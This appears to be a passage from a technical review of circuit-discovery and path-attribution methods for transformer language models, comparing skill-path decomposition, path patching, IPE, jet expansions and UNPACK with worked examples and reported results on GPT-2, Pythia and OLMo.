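The next step reduces the full graph to circuit graphs. Chen and colleagues use ACDC by default, with patching and KL divergence. In their summary of this step, they describe ACDC as removing the components that change the output significantly. This must be a slip, because ACDC keeps those components and removes the rest.

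Researchers who use ACDC normally extract one graph for a whole dataset. Chen and colleagues extract one for every ten samples because their next step counts how often each path occurs across a large set of graphs.

This search takes a lot of compute, which the paper lists first among the method's limitations. The paper gives the complexity of one search as O(L²N²), where L is the number of layers and N is the number of components per layer. The search runs three times for each group of inputs, once with the inputs in their original form and once with each of two altered forms. For 10,000 samples in groups of ten, that means 3,000 searches and, at about one run per edge, roughly 130 million runs of GPT-2 small.

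Chen and colleagues also tried four other pruning methods in place of ACDC, including EAP and Edge Pruning. The steps before and after pruning stay the same, so someone who distrusts ACDC can still use the rest of the method.

But the pruning step is open to their own objection to ablation. ACDC tests edges one at a time, and a path stays in the graph only if all its edges survive. If two edges back each other up, ACDC may delete one, which removes every path through it before anyone counts the paths. The decomposition gives a chain its own terms in the sum, but pruning doesn't test the chain as a whole.

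### Counting the paths that appear only with the skill

Chen and colleagues call the last step post-pruning causal mediation. Causal mediation analysis generally asks how much of a cause's effect passes through some intermediate part. Here they divide the influences on the model's output into three kinds:

- **Skill effect:** the influence of the skill under study.
- **Self effect:** the influence of the last token alone. Given "Francis", for instance, the model may predict "Bacon" from memory.
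- **Background effect:** the influence of any other skills that the rest of the text calls on.

Their example is the input "Generate a question with a", after which GPT-2 small predicts "question". Induction would give this answer, because "question" followed "a" earlier in the sentence. But the last "a" alone makes some nouns likely, and the words before it narrow the choice further, so the model's probabilities reflect all three effects.

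To separate them, Chen and colleagues make two altered versions of each input. The background text lacks the skill's trigger, and the self text keeps only the end of the input. They prune on all three versions, which yields an original graph, a background graph and a self graph. They then measure a path's effect by how often it occurs:

Eff(path) = (inputs whose graph contains the path) / (all inputs)

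For the skill effect, they count an input only if the path is in its original graph and in neither of the others:

Eff_skill(path) = (inputs with the path in the original graph, but not in the background or self graph) / (all inputs)

A path belongs to the skill graph if this score is greater than a threshold δ. Suppose a researcher has ten inputs, each with its three graphs, and finds a certain path in the following places. (In practice each "input" would be a group of ten samples.)

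| Input | In original graph | In background graph | In self graph | Counts towards the skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| 8 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| 9 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| 10 | No | No | No | No |

The path is in nine of the ten original graphs, but inputs 8 and 9 don't count, so it scores 7/10 = 0.7. It would enter the skill graph at δ = 0.6 but not at δ = 0.7. Chen and colleagues varied δ from 0 to 1 and found that values between 0.6 and 0.7 gave the best balance among the number of paths, the KL divergence and the task accuracy.

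The formula is applied to each input separately, so it isn't the same as subtracting one rate from another. If the background graph and the self graph that contain the path both came from input 8, only that input would drop out and the score would be 0.8. If the background graph that contains the path came from input 10 instead, it would not lower the score, because the path was not in that input's original graph.

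Counting whole chains can identify skill-specific structure that counting edges would miss. Suppose an edge from u to v is in all ten original graphs but also in six of the background graphs. It scores at most 0.4, as expected of an edge that serves several purposes. The longer chain from u through v to w might be in eight original graphs and none of the altered ones, for a score of 0.8. The chain would then be specific to the skill even though one of its edges is not. This is the best reason to describe a skill by paths, since every edge in a path is already in the circuit graph.

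The word "effect" is misleading. Researchers who ablate a component usually report a change in the output, such as a change in logits, but Eff_skill is a frequency. A path that barely affects the answer can score 1 if all of its edges survive pruning on every original input and at least one is pruned on each altered input. The threshold τ inside ACDC therefore matters as much as δ, because it determines how little influence an edge can have and still stay in the graph.

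### The altered texts

In the 2024 preprint, Chen and colleagues give examples of the texts. One induction input is "chinese lesson 1.2: chinese", after which the model should predict "lesson". Its background text, "chinese lesson 1.2: The", keeps the earlier words, but the last word no longer matches any of them, so the model has no earlier pattern to continue. The self text is the last token, "chinese", with no context.

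Neither altered text would be enough alone. The background text has the original's topic and numbering, so it can reveal paths that respond to those, but not what the model associates with a final "chinese". The self text reveals only those associations. For in-context learning, where the model answers a question after several worked examples, the self text keeps the closing prompt without the examples.

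A background text has to remove the skill but keep everything else the model might be doing. Swapping the last word doesn't always achieve this. In the prompt "3 + 4 = 7, 3 + 4 =", replacing the final "=" with "The" removes the reason to add as well as the reason to copy. A background text of "=" alone also gives the model nothing to add. With either text, a path for addition would appear only in the original graph, so the formula would include it in induction. Changing only the first sum would avoid this mistake, as it does for circuit graphs.

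The threshold helps exclude a second skill when only a few prompts involve it. If one prompt in twenty involved a sum, about 40% of the groups of ten would include at least one such prompt, since 1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40. A path for addition would then score at most about 0.4, below the 0.6 threshold. For the mixed datasets in Chen and colleagues' first complaint, the variety of the prompts may therefore do as much as the altered texts to exclude arithmetic. The altered texts matter more for abilities that nearly every input requires, such as ordinary grammar, because frequency alone can't separate them from the skill.

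Chen and colleagues compared four ways of making the background text and found similar background effects, which suggests that the result doesn't depend on one particular wording. The comparison would not reveal a problem that all four versions share.

### The three skills and their data

Chen and colleagues apply the method to three skills that they regard as successive levels of complexity.

The **previous-token skill** is receiving information from the token before the current one. It is an unusual choice of skill because it doesn't correspond to any particular kind of answer. It is an intermediate step in the induction mechanism, and the model could use the same information for many other predictions.

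The **induction skill** is continuing a repeated sequence.

The **in-context learning skill** is the ability to recognise the pattern in a set of worked examples and produce an answer that fits it. A prompt might give several film reviews, each followed by the label "positive" or "negative", and then a review without a label.

Chen and colleagues argue that induction requires the previous-token skill, and that in-context learning requires finding similar patterns across the examples. If so, the paths of a simpler skill should reappear among those of a more complex one. They chose these skills mainly because they expected this.

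They collected more than 10,000 samples from five sources: WikiQA (questions with answers from Wikipedia), SST-2 (film-review sentences with sentiment labels), BIG-bench (a large collection of tests for language models), and OpenOrca and OpenHermes (both largely machine-written instructions and answers). In-context learning has four separate datasets.

| Dataset | Task |
|---|---|
| ICL1 | Judging the sentiment of film reviews (SST-2) |
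| ICL2 | Counting objects in a list |
| ICL3 | Answering factual questions based on Wikidata |
| ICL4 | Reasoning about the colours of objects |

Having four datasets for in-context learning is useful because paths for the general skill should recur in all of them, while paths for sentiment or counting should not. The previous-token and induction skills have one dataset each. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one model, GPT-2 small, and a few skills.

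### What the method produces

The method finds hundreds of paths for each skill, although the term "skill path" suggests a single chain. The skill graph for the previous-token skill has 325 paths, and the one for induction has 466. The four in-context learning graphs have between 537 and 622 paths. These are tiny fractions of the model's possible paths, but still too many for anyone to read as a mechanism in the way one can read the seven roles in the IOI circuit.

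Chen and colleagues summarise a skill graph by listing its key receivers, the components at which more than ten paths arrive. The graph for induction has 11, including [2, 20], which is the seventh head of layer 2 followed by that layer's MLP. The list shows where paths converge but not what the components do. Chen and colleagues leave such questions about representations to future work.

Chen and colleagues also give up faithfulness as a test. In their account, a complete circuit contains the background, skill and self effects, while a skill graph contains only the skill effect, so it should not reproduce the model's output when run alone. The argument is sound, but low faithfulness then no longer counts against a skill graph, even if its paths are wrong. They therefore rely on other tests. When they removed the skill paths, the model almost never gave its original answer. They also applied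 the method to IOI and report finding paths for duplication, previous-token, induction, inhibition and name-mover skills, nested in a way that agrees with the edges of the original circuit.

### How the 2024 and 2026 versions differ

In the preprint, Chen and colleagues present the method mainly as an alternative to ablating single edges, arguing that focusing on individual edges misses causal relationships that run along a whole path. By 2026 they were presenting it as a way to extract paths from circuit graphs found by existing methods, and they had changed the pruning step accordingly.

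| | December 2024 preprint | AAAI 2026 paper |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Greedy search | ACDC by default |
| Replacement value | Zero | The value from a matched input |
| What pruning tries to preserve | The model's top-ranked token | All of the model's probabilities, compared by KL divergence |

Each of these changes could alter which edges survive. Zeroing an edge and patching it can give opposite results, as they did in the toy transformer that Miller and colleagues tested. Preserving the top-ranked token is a looser requirement than preserving the whole distribution. In the IOI task, for example, a search that checks only whether "Mary" still comes first need not keep the negative name movers.

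The 2026 paper reports the same results as the preprint despite the change in pruning procedure. All 54 accuracy figures in the table for the removal experiment, which covers six sets of samples under nine conditions, are identical in the two versions. The 2026 paper also reuses the preprint's figures for how far the skills' paths overlap, but changes the row's label from "Ours" to "ACDC+Ours". It is therefore unclear which procedure the published figures describe. Chen and colleagues have released their code, so other researchers could run both procedures and compare the results.

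## The view that a path must be measured by intervening on the model

Chen and colleagues score a skill path by its frequency, which doesn't show how much the output would change if the path carried something else. Other researchers measure that change directly by altering what travels along chosen paths and comparing the outputs. They leave the network's functions as they are and add no compensation terms.

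### Hypotheses about sets of paths

This approach, path patching, began with Wang and colleagues' work on the IOI circuit, where they measured how one attention head, the sender, affects the query, key or value input of a later head, the receiver. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Redwood Research extended it to any set of paths from input to output. The researcher picks a dataset and lists the paths they think matter for the model's behaviour on it. Those paths receive the real input x, and all other paths receive a different, counterfactual input x′. If the list is right, the output should stay the same.

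In practice it almost never stays exactly the same, so Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues measure the average unexplained effect (AUE):

AUE = average of δ(G(x), G_H(x, x′)) over many pairs of inputs

Here G is the model, G_H is the model with x′ on the unlisted paths, and δ is a measure of difference, such as KL divergence or the absolute difference in loss. They compare this with the average total effect (ATE), the value they get when every path receives x′:

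proportion explained = 1 − AUE / ATE

δ applies to each example before averaging, so errors in opposite directions can't cancel. Wang and colleagues' faithfulness score instead compares two averages, so a circuit that overshoots on some sentences and undershoots on others could still look faithful.

### Rewriting the network as a tree

Paths share components, so an ordinary run of the model can't give each path its own input. In the small network from the first section, f₁(f₀(x) + x) + f₀(x) + x, the output of f₀ goes both to f₁ and straight to the final sum. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues copy every component whose output has more than one destination, along with everything that feeds it, until no two destinations share a copy. The result is a tree with one copy of the input for each path:

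G_T(x₀, x₁, x₂, x₃) = f₁(f₀(x₃) + x₂) + f₀(x₁) + x₀

If all four inputs are equal, the tree gives the same output as the original network. The researcher tests the claim that f₁ does not use f₀ by setting x₃ to x′ and leaving the other three inputs unchanged.

Suppose f₀(x) = x, f₁(z) = z², x = 1 and x′ = 0. The normal output is 2² + 1 + 1 = 6. With x₃ = 0 it is 1² + 1 + 1 = 3, so changing this path lowers the output by 3. This avoids having to decide how much of f₁'s output belongs to each of the two paths that enter it, which was the difficulty with the algebraic expansion. But the answer depends on what the other paths carry. If x₂ were already 0, the same change would lower the output by only 1. Liu, Ganguli and colleagues (2026) count 2^(k−1) such contexts for each path in a network with k paths in *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution*.

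Researchers don't have to build the whole tree for GPT-2, because all unlisted paths receive the same x′ and the software can compute a repeated term once and reuse it. Sharing x′ also affects which paths count as unimportant. If f₀(x) is roughly −x, the path through f₀ and the path around it cancel. Each looks important when the researcher changes it alone, but changing both to the same x′ leaves their sum near zero. Using two different counterfactuals would break the cancellation. *Causal scrubbing*, which describes the broader Redwood method that the tree comes from, treats these choices as different hypotheses, which become more specific as the researcher draws the replacement inputs more independently.

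### Refining the account of induction

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used path patching to test the simple account of induction in their two-layer, attention-only model. They measured the loss on the actual next token in 100,000 passages of web text. From the attention patterns, they identified one previous-token head in the first layer and two induction heads in the second, labeled 1.5 and 1.6 (layer.head, both counted from 0). Sending x′ along every path through the two induction heads changed the loss by 0.702 per token on average, and they used this change as the zero point of their scale.

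They first restricted one input of the induction heads at a time:

- **Value:** if it could depend only on the token B, with no detour through a first-layer head, the hypothesis explained 64.1% of the effect.
- **Query:** if it could depend only on the current token, again with no detour, the figure was 48.7%.
- **Key:** if it could depend only on the previous-token head, the figure was 53.3%.

Imposing all three restrictions at once gives the simple mechanism, to which they then added paths in three rounds.

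| Hypothesis | Paths added | Proportion explained |
|---|---|---|
| Simple mechanism | None | 28.2% |
| Positional | Detours through first-layer heads from the same tokens | 48.6% |
| Long | Paths from a window of three recent tokens into the query and key | 55.2% |
| Final | Paths from the attended token itself into the key of head 1.5 | 73.5% |

The first round was based on the observation that several first-layer heads attend to their own position. Such a head passes on a transformed copy of the token, which an induction head could read as well as the original. Allowing paths through these heads raised the figure for the value to 86.2% and for the query to 72.6%, but the key reached only 55.8%. That suggested the key also depends on tokens from before A. The second round therefore allowed for the possibility that the model might be matching a longer phrase, so that "A₁ A₂ B ... A₁ A₂"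 leads to B.

In the third round, they looked at individual tokens to see where the patched model went wrong. It did worse on words such as "Newport" that had already appeared in the text. They proposed that head 1.5 also "parrots", meaning that it raises the probability of earlier tokens of a kind that tends to recur, regardless of what came before them. To check this, they compared two subsets of the data. The long hypothesis explained about 76% of the effect on tokens where induction helps, but only about 46% on uncommon tokens that had occurred earlier. Parroting requires information about which token the head is attending to, and the added paths supply it.

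The 73.5% is therefore a share of everything these two heads do on web text. Some of the added paths serve parroting, so the description with the better score is not a purer description of induction. Chen and colleagues' complaint about circuit graphs also applies here, although the researchers noticed the second skill because their first hypothesis failed.

### Which heads of GPT-2 use a number

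In a second experiment, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues gave GPT-2 prompts of the form "The organization estimates that [N]-", with N from 0 to 100. The model tends to continue with a number somewhat larger than N. To find the heads that use the value of N, they sent a prompt with a different number along all paths through each of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small, one head at a time, and measured the KL divergence from the normal output.

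Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues compared this with adding random noise to the input, which picked out additional heads, including 5.6 and 6.1. Noise on the paths through these two heads lowered the probability of a numerical continuation from 88.1% to 82.5% and 83.9% respectively. Using a different number instead of noise left it at 88.0% and 88.3%. They suggest that the two heads detect that N is a number without using its value. If so, the counterfactual prompts correctly exclude them, because every counterfactual also contains a number.

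They then built a hypothesis by adding heads in order of their individual effects. Keeping only the paths through heads 9.1 and 8.8, plus those that pass through no head, recovered 72.8% of the effect. With eight heads, this rose to 98.0%. The MLPs stayed in place throughout, so the result narrows down which heads matter but doesn't show what happens between them.

A high score shows that a set of paths is sufficient, but the set may be incomplete, as with circuit graphs. In Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' example, identical components decide a behaviour by majority vote, so any majority of them reaches an average unexplained effect (AUE) of 0 without the rest. The score also applies to the whole set, so it can't be used to rank the paths within it.

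### Isolating one path at a time

*IPE* (Brunello, Cerutti and colleagues, 2025) scores each path separately. Its method, Isolating Path Effects, removes one path that runs from the input embeddings to the logits and leaves every other path untouched.

Take a chain a → b → c → d, where d stands for the logits. Let xₐ, x_b and x_c be the components' normal inputs, and fₐ, f_b and f_c their functions. The method tracks Δm, the change in the message that each component sends to the next:

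Δmₐ = −fₐ(xₐ)

Δm_b = f_b(x_b + Δmₐ) − f_b(x_b)

Δm_c = f_c(x_c + Δm_b) − f_c(x_c)

The first line removes a's output, but only from the input to b. Everything else that b normally receives is still in x_b. The second line runs b with and without a's contribution and takes the difference, which goes to c and nowhere else. Substituting the first two lines into the third gives

Δm_c = f_c(x_c + f_b(x_b − fₐ(xₐ)) − f_b(x_b)) − f_c(x_c)

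(The paper prints a plus sign before fₐ(xₐ) in this expanded line, which contradicts its first step.) Finally, Brunello and colleagues add Δm_c to the last residual stream and compute the new logits. Their counterfactual version differs only in the first line, which becomes Δmₐ = fₐ(x′ₐ) − fₐ(xₐ), where x′ₐ is a's input on the other prompt.

In the small network above, the counterfactual version changes f₀'s output by −1. f₁ then changes by (2 − 1)² − 2² = −3, so the output falls by 3, as it did in the tree. The two methods must agree here because both change the input to one path and hold all the others fixed. IPE has the advantage of running only the components on the path.

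Patching an edge is a much blunter intervention. If a researcher patches the edge from one MLP to the next, the second MLP's altered output spreads to every later component, and the replacement value reflects every route into the first MLP. With the 26 options per layer from the first section, the edge from the sixth MLP of GPT-2 small to the seventh lies on

13 × 26¹⁰ ≈ 1.8 × 10¹⁵ paths

and patching it changes all of them together.

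### Searching backwards from the logits

Scoring a path is cheap, but there are far too many to score them all. Brunello and colleagues therefore build paths backwards:

1. Start at the logits and consider every component that feeds them.
2. Score each partial path, from that component's whole output to the logits.
3. Discard the partial paths that score below a threshold, and extend the others by one earlier component.
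4. Repeat until the surviving paths reach the input embeddings.

They rejected a forward search because the effect of an unfinished path would depend on all its possible continuations. Estimating that effect from gradients worked badly in the early layers, where a forward search begins.

In the counterfactual version, the score combines the answer's loss of probability with the gain of the answer that suits the other prompt:

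score = ½ · [(P*(t′) − P(t′)) / P(t′) + (P(t) − P*(t)) / P*(t)]

Here t is the original answer and t′ the counterfactual one. P is a probability in the normal run, and P* is the probability after the change to the path.

The search relies on the assumption that a complete path contributes no more than the partial path it extends. This assumption can fail when contributions cancel. If a head receives two signals that normally offset each other, so that its output is close to zero, its partial path also scores close to zero. The search then discards that path, even though removing either signal alone would change the answer. Liu and colleagues measured cancellation in small image classifiers and found that the ratio of gross to net contributions was about three times as high for paths as for edges.

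Liu and colleagues measure a path by multiplying the gradients along it, and their search for the strongest paths does not need this assumption. It computes a guaranteed upper limit for every unfinished path and always extends the one with the highest limit. It found the 100,000 strongest of about 1.5 × 10²⁸ paths through a 12-layer network in 11 minutes on a laptop. But that network had only 128 neurons per layer. In GPT-2 small, a single matrix of neuron-level gradients between layers would take up 2.5 terabytes.

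### How well IPE recovers circuits

Brunello and colleagues first compared their paths with the hand-found IOI circuit, leaving out its negative name movers. With a threshold of 10⁻⁴, the paths included 97.5% of the circuit's nodes and 47.6% of its edges. They attribute the gap to the much larger number of possible edges. Neither figure accounts for extra components, and lowering the threshold makes the search return exponentially more of them, so a high rate of recovery depends partly on how long the search runs. The version that removes paths and the version that uses counterfactuals missed different nodes, but together they found all of the circuit's nodes.

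They then entered IPE in the MIB benchmark, which scores circuits by CPR (higher is better) and CMD (lower is better). MIB requires a score for each edge, so they added up the scores of all the paths that include that edge. Each cell below gives CPR, then CMD.

| Method | IOI, GPT-2 small | IOI, Qwen 2.5 | Multiple choice, Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.25 / 0.75 | 0.28 / 0.72 | 0.27 / 0.73 |
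| Patching each edge | 2.30 / 0.02 | 1.21 / 0.49 | 0.85 / 0.36 |
| EAP-IG, blending activations | 1.82 / 0.03 | 1.63 / 0.01 | 0.77 / 0.05 |
| IPE, removing paths | 0.72 / 0.28 | 0.42 / 0.58 | 0.47 / 0.53 |
| IPE, counterfactual | 2.24 / 0.02 | 0.35 / 0.57 | 0.45 / 0.54 |

On GPT-2, the counterfactual version was among the best methods, but patching single edges did just as well. The CPR of 2.24 and the CMD of 0.02 must come from different selections of edges, because by MIB's formulas CMD is never less than CPR minus 1.

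On Qwen 2.5, IPE did only modestly better than random edges. Brunello and colleagues think the search found too few edges for a model of that size. More layers mean many more possible paths, and the search keeps finding new combinations of the same edges but few new edges. A lower threshold would help, but the computation required grows exponentially as the threshold falls, and they consider the current version unsuitable for much larger models. If they are right, the poor scores result from an incomplete search and are little evidence about how well IPE measures a path. The benchmark can't settle this, because adding path scores into edge scores discards the information IPE was designed to obtain.

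### Is path patching still about edges?

Chen and colleagues object that path patching, even with the tree rewriting, ablates only one component or edge, and so can't avoid preemption or non-transitivity.

That fairly describes how many researchers use the term. *APP* (Andersen, Rudman and colleagues, 2025) defines a path by a sender and a receiver, and tests attention heads one at a time. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines path patching as replacing the value on an edge. Even Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues changed all the paths through a head together in their GPT-2 experiment. Brunello and colleagues make a similar criticism of current path patching, but say that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' notion of a path agrees with their own.

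The charge is wrong about Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' definitions. Their hypotheses are sets of paths, and the tree has a separate input for each path. Changing x₃ in the example affects only one complete path.

Chen and colleagues cite Mueller (2024), *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, for the two pitfalls, but Mueller disagrees with them about non-transitivity. He says that path patching should treat all the nodes in a path as a single cause, and that effects within the path are then transitive. In the earlier example of heads u and v, ablating u has no effect because its two influences on the logit cancel, but patching only the path from u through v would lower the logit by 1. Non-transitivity can return when one path acts on the output through another.

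Preemption is harder to dismiss. Suppose a backup name mover stays idle because it reads the main name mover's output. If a researcher patches only the direct path from the main head to the logits, the backup still reads the normal output and stays idle, so the patch measures the main head's full contribution. But patching the idle backup alone changes nothing, so the researcher has to change both heads' paths together to find it.

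Mueller's other worry is overdetermination, in which two simultaneous causes are each enough to produce the effect, like two rocks that hit a bottle at the same moment. Changing either path alone, with either path patching or IPE, would then have no effect. Mueller notes that nobody had yet shown this in a large language model, where parallel contributions usually add up and each has a measurable effect.

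## The view that paths should be read from a linearised model

Path patching and IPE keep a model's nonlinear functions and measure the effect of changing what a path carries. Other methods first turn the computation into a sum and list its terms, which gives each path's contribution without a separate intervention. To do this, they must freeze or approximate softmax, LayerNorm and the activation functions.

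The most thorough linearisation freezes every nonlinear operation. *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* treats each operation as a matrix A(x) multiplied by the input x, where the matrix depends on x. Fixing every A(x) at its value for one text turns the model into a linear system that reproduces the original output for that text with a relative error below 10⁻¹³.

Such a close match doesn't show how the model would respond to a change. Suppose one head adds 2 to an MLP neuron's input and another adds −3. The input is −1, and GELU turns it into −0.16, which is the same as multiplying it by 0.16. With that multiplier frozen, the two heads contribute 0.32 and −0.48, which add up to the neuron's actual output. Removing the second head would raise the output by 0.48 in the linearised model. In the real network, the input becomes 2 and the output rises by 2.11, more than four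 times as much.

### Jet expansions

Chen, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Jet Expansions of Residual Computation*, approximate the nonlinear functions instead. (They are a separate group from the one behind skill paths.) A Taylor expansion approximates a smooth function near a chosen point from its value there (order 0), its slope (order 1), its curvature (order 2) and so on. A jet is a Taylor expansion cut off at order k and treated as a function in its own right, so that one jet can feed another. The method relies on a rule for splitting a function of a sum:

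Jᵏf(x₀ + x₁) = w₀ · Jᵏf(x₀) + w₁ · Jᵏf(x₁) + remainder

Here Jᵏf(x₀) is the expansion of f around x₀, and the weights w₀ and w₁ are at least 0 and add up to 1. Chen, Xu and colleagues either set the weights equal or adjust them to make the remainder small.

Take a network with two blocks, γ₁ and γ₂, and a decoder, Dec, which consists of the final normalisation and the unembedding. If x₀ is the token's embedding and x₁ = γ₁(x₀), the output is

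Dec(x₀ + x₁ + γ₂(x₀ + x₁))

The first step applies the rule to γ₂ to split its output into one term centred on x₀ and another centred on x₁. The stream then has four parts, and the second step applies the rule to the decoder with them as centres. At order 0, with v₀ to v₃ as the decoder's weights, this gives four paths.

| Route | Term |
|---|---|
| Skips both blocks | v₀ · Dec(x₀) |
| Block 1 only | v₁ · Dec(x₁) |
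| Block 2 only | v₂ · Dec(w₀ · γ₂(x₀)) |
| Block 1, then block 2 | v₃ · Dec(w₁ · γ₂(x₁)) |

With L blocks, the same procedure gives 2ᴸ paths.

The small network used earlier to explain path patching illustrates the approximation. With γ₁(x) = x, γ₂(z) = z², an input of 1 and no decoder, the output is 1 + 1 + 4 = 6. The two routes that avoid block 2 contribute 1 each, and with equal weights the 4 from block 2 splits as follows.

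| Order | Block 2 only | Block 1, then block 2 | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The remainder disappears at order 2, but the paths are no longer really separate. Above order 0, the method evaluates each expansion at the whole stream, x₀ + x₁, so the term for "block 2 only" also depends on what block 1 produced. At order 2, each expansion alone gives the full 4, and only the weights determine how much of it is assigned to each path. Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 would give 3.6 and 0.4, again with no remainder.

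The version presented at the ICLR conference, *Decomposing LLM Computation with Jets* (2026), proves that networks whose only nonlinearity is ReLU (which turns negative inputs into 0) have exact expansions of order 1, but the weights on the expansions have to change with the input. If two contributions to a neuron are 3 and −1, the expansion around 3 is right and must get all the weight. If they are 1 and −3, the expansion around −3 must get all the weight. Choosing correctly requires knowing the sign of the total, which depends on both paths.

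Chen, Xu and colleagues say that the remainder doesn't generally vanish as the order rises. They present jets as a way to rewrite a computation, with no guarantee of a close approximation.

### What the jet experiments found

One experiment expanded only the decoder, using the output of each block as a centre. For GPT-Neo 2.7B, an open model with 32 blocks, this gives one term per block, each with its own most likely next token. On the text "new simple neural architecture, the Transformer", the combined terms had a cosine similarity of 0.993 with the model's logits (1 means the vectors point the same way) and gave the same most likely token as the model at every position. Over 100 sentences and several GPT models, the average similarity was usually between 0.85 and 1.

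These scores are good, but they don't test an expansion into single paths, because each block's output already mixes all the paths that enter the block. Chen, Xu and colleagues had also fitted the weights in the GPT-Neo example to that text.

For single paths, they kept routes from a token's embedding to the logits that avoid attention and pass through at most one MLP. Such a path depends only on the current token, so they could run it on the whole vocabulary without any test sentences. This produced a table of bigrams, each pairing a token with a next token that the path promotes.

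In OLMo-7B, an open model with public training checkpoints, the path through one MLP promoted the ending "'t", and removing that MLP lowered the ending's logit by 9.73. The path through another promoted "-ing", but removing that MLP lowered the logit by only 0.58. For four first-layer attention heads, identified from similar tables of three tokens, the drops ranged from 0.0001 to 0.16. Chen, Xu and colleagues suggest that other components may have the same effects, and that they had selected only some of the relevant paths. The tables predicted the direction of each change correctly but its size poorly.

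Researchers can also use the tables to compare versions of a model. During OLMo's training, the loss improved little after the first 50,000 steps, but the strongest bigrams kept approaching those of the finished model. In Meta's Llama 2, training on human feedback lowered the score on ToxiGen, a test of toxic output, from 21.25 to 0, but the total probability of toxic bigrams fell by only 2%, from 0.03445 to 0.03377. Chen, Xu and colleagues conclude that the training hides toxic associations without removing them.

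The bigrams alone are weak evidence for this, because human feedback could change how the model behaves in context without changing these short paths. The 2026 version acknowledges that the remainder is large here, since a model does far more than predict from the current token. A separate test supports the conclusion better. After the most provocative prompts, the tuned model still produced toxic text 84% of the time, compared with 88% for the original.

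### UNPACK

Chen, van Stein and Plaat (2026), in *Every Component is a Lookup*, use no Taylor expansion and train no extra network. Their method, UNPACK, runs the model once and passes credit for the answer backwards. Like the skill-path decomposition, it writes heads and MLPs in a common form:

component output = φ(S) · U

Here φ(S) is a head's attention weights or an MLP's neuron activations, and U is what the head would copy from each position or what each neuron writes to the stream. UNPACK keeps φ(S) at its observed value, and treats LayerNorm's divisor as a constant. The recursion has five steps:

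1. Measure each component's direct contribution to the answer's logit. This is its initial credit.
2. Divide a head's credit among the positions it read, or an MLP's among its neurons, according to how much each one contributed to the output.
3. At each position a head read, assign a third of the credit to the key, a third to the query and a third to the value. Divide each third among earlier components by their shares of the attention score or of the value.
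4. At each neuron, divide the credit among earlier components by their shares of the neuron's input.
5. Repeat until all the credit reaches the token embeddings or becomes too small to follow.

Each chain traced this way is a path, labelled with the branch it takes at every head. The edges in a skill graph lack these labels. But the credit at each head is split into equal thirds by convention, so it doesn't show whether the head depended more on its key or its value.

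Dividing by shares is unstable when positive and negative contributions nearly cancel, because a small total makes each share huge. UNPACK therefore sets a minimum size for the divisor:

share of component j = sⱼ / D, where |D| = max(|Σs|, 0.8 · Σ|s|)

and D has the same sign as Σs. Suppose three components send 1, 2 and −1 to a neuron. The total is 2, but the absolute values add up to 4, so D is 3.2. The shares are 0.31, 0.63 and −0.31, which add up to 0.625, and the other 37.5% of the neuron's credit disappears. Without the floor, UNPACK's ranking of input tokens was no better than chance on a small test. Any floor from 0.2 upwards worked about equally well.

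### How UNPACK compares with interventions

Chen, van Stein and Plaat tested the strength of single connections in five models from the open Pythia family, with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They summed each component's contributions to later attention scores and, separately, to later MLP neurons. They then cut each kind of connection and measured the rise in perplexity, a measure of prediction error. Within a layer, the Spearman correlation between these sums and the rise in perplexity (1 means the same ranking) averaged 0.72 to 0.86 for attention and 0.86 to 0.96 for MLPs.

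The agreement is strong across a fortyfold range of model sizes. But the test covered about five components per layer, chosen to span the range of scores, which makes a high correlation easier to obtain. The scores also come from the stage before the recursion, so the result doesn't show how accurate long paths are.

The test on the IOI task is more directly relevant to paths. Chen, van Stein and Plaat started the recursion at heads in the known circuit and ranked the earlier heads that fed them. The ranks below are medians over 100 prompts for the highest-ranked head in each role.

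| Connection | Branch | Rank without layer 0 | How often found | Rank with layer 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S-inhibition to name mover | Query | 1 | 100% | 3 |
| Duplicate-token to S-inhibition | Value | 1 | 95% | 1 |
| Induction to S-inhibition | Value | 2 | 96% | 5 |
| Previous-token to induction | Key | 3 | 98% | 7 |

They treat the two middle rows as one connection, for three in all. The branches are also correct. S-inhibition heads rank first among the inputs to the name movers' queries but tenth among the inputs to their keys, as expected if they change what the name movers attend to. UNPACK recovered all this from single runs, whereas Wang and colleagues needed a separate intervention for each connection.

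They also checked how much credit individual tokens received. When the target was the repeated name, its first occurrence received 22.2% of the positive credit and its second occurrence received only 7.3%. In control prompts where no name repeats, a name in the second position received 23.9% for predicting itself. The drop fits the known mechanism, in which the second occurrence leads the model to suppress the name.

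### Contribution and causal effect

The ranks in the last column are mostly worse because heads in layer 0 receive high credit on almost any prompt. Head 0.1, for example, supplied 13.1% of the credit entering the name movers on IOI prompts and 16.7% on the controls. Head 3.0 supplied 4.4% of the credit entering the S-inhibition heads on IOI prompts but only 0.2% on the controls. Chen, van Stein and Plaat suggest that the layer-0 heads act like a bias, a constant that the model adds whatever the task.

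Patching misses a constant that is the same on both matched prompts, but UNPACK counts it because it still contributes to the logit. Contribution measures what a component supplied in the actual run, while causal effect measures how the output would differ if the component had supplied something else.

Leaving out layer 0 improves the ranks, but it is crude because it also discards two of the three duplicate-token heads in the IOI circuit, including head 0.1. Wang and colleagues found by intervention that these heads matter to the task. It is better to compare each prompt with a matched control, as a skill graph does with its background text, but this requires a well-chosen altered input, which UNPACK was supposed to avoid. For the Greater-Than task, no suitable control was available, and constant contributions could not be separated from useful ones.

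UNPACK can also give a low rank to a head that path patching found important. In the Greater-Than circuit, earlier researchers had used path patching to show that the MLP in layer 8 relies on six heads. UNPACK ranked one of them second among that MLP's inputs but another 31st, even with layer 0 left out.

Measuring contribution has an advantage when components back each other up. UNPACK credits the main head for the work it did in the original run, even if ablating that head would change little. But UNPACK gives almost no credit to an idle backup, so it can't predict what would happen if the main head failed. Chen, van Stein and Plaat therefore recommend using UNPACK alongside interventions.

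### Attribution graphs

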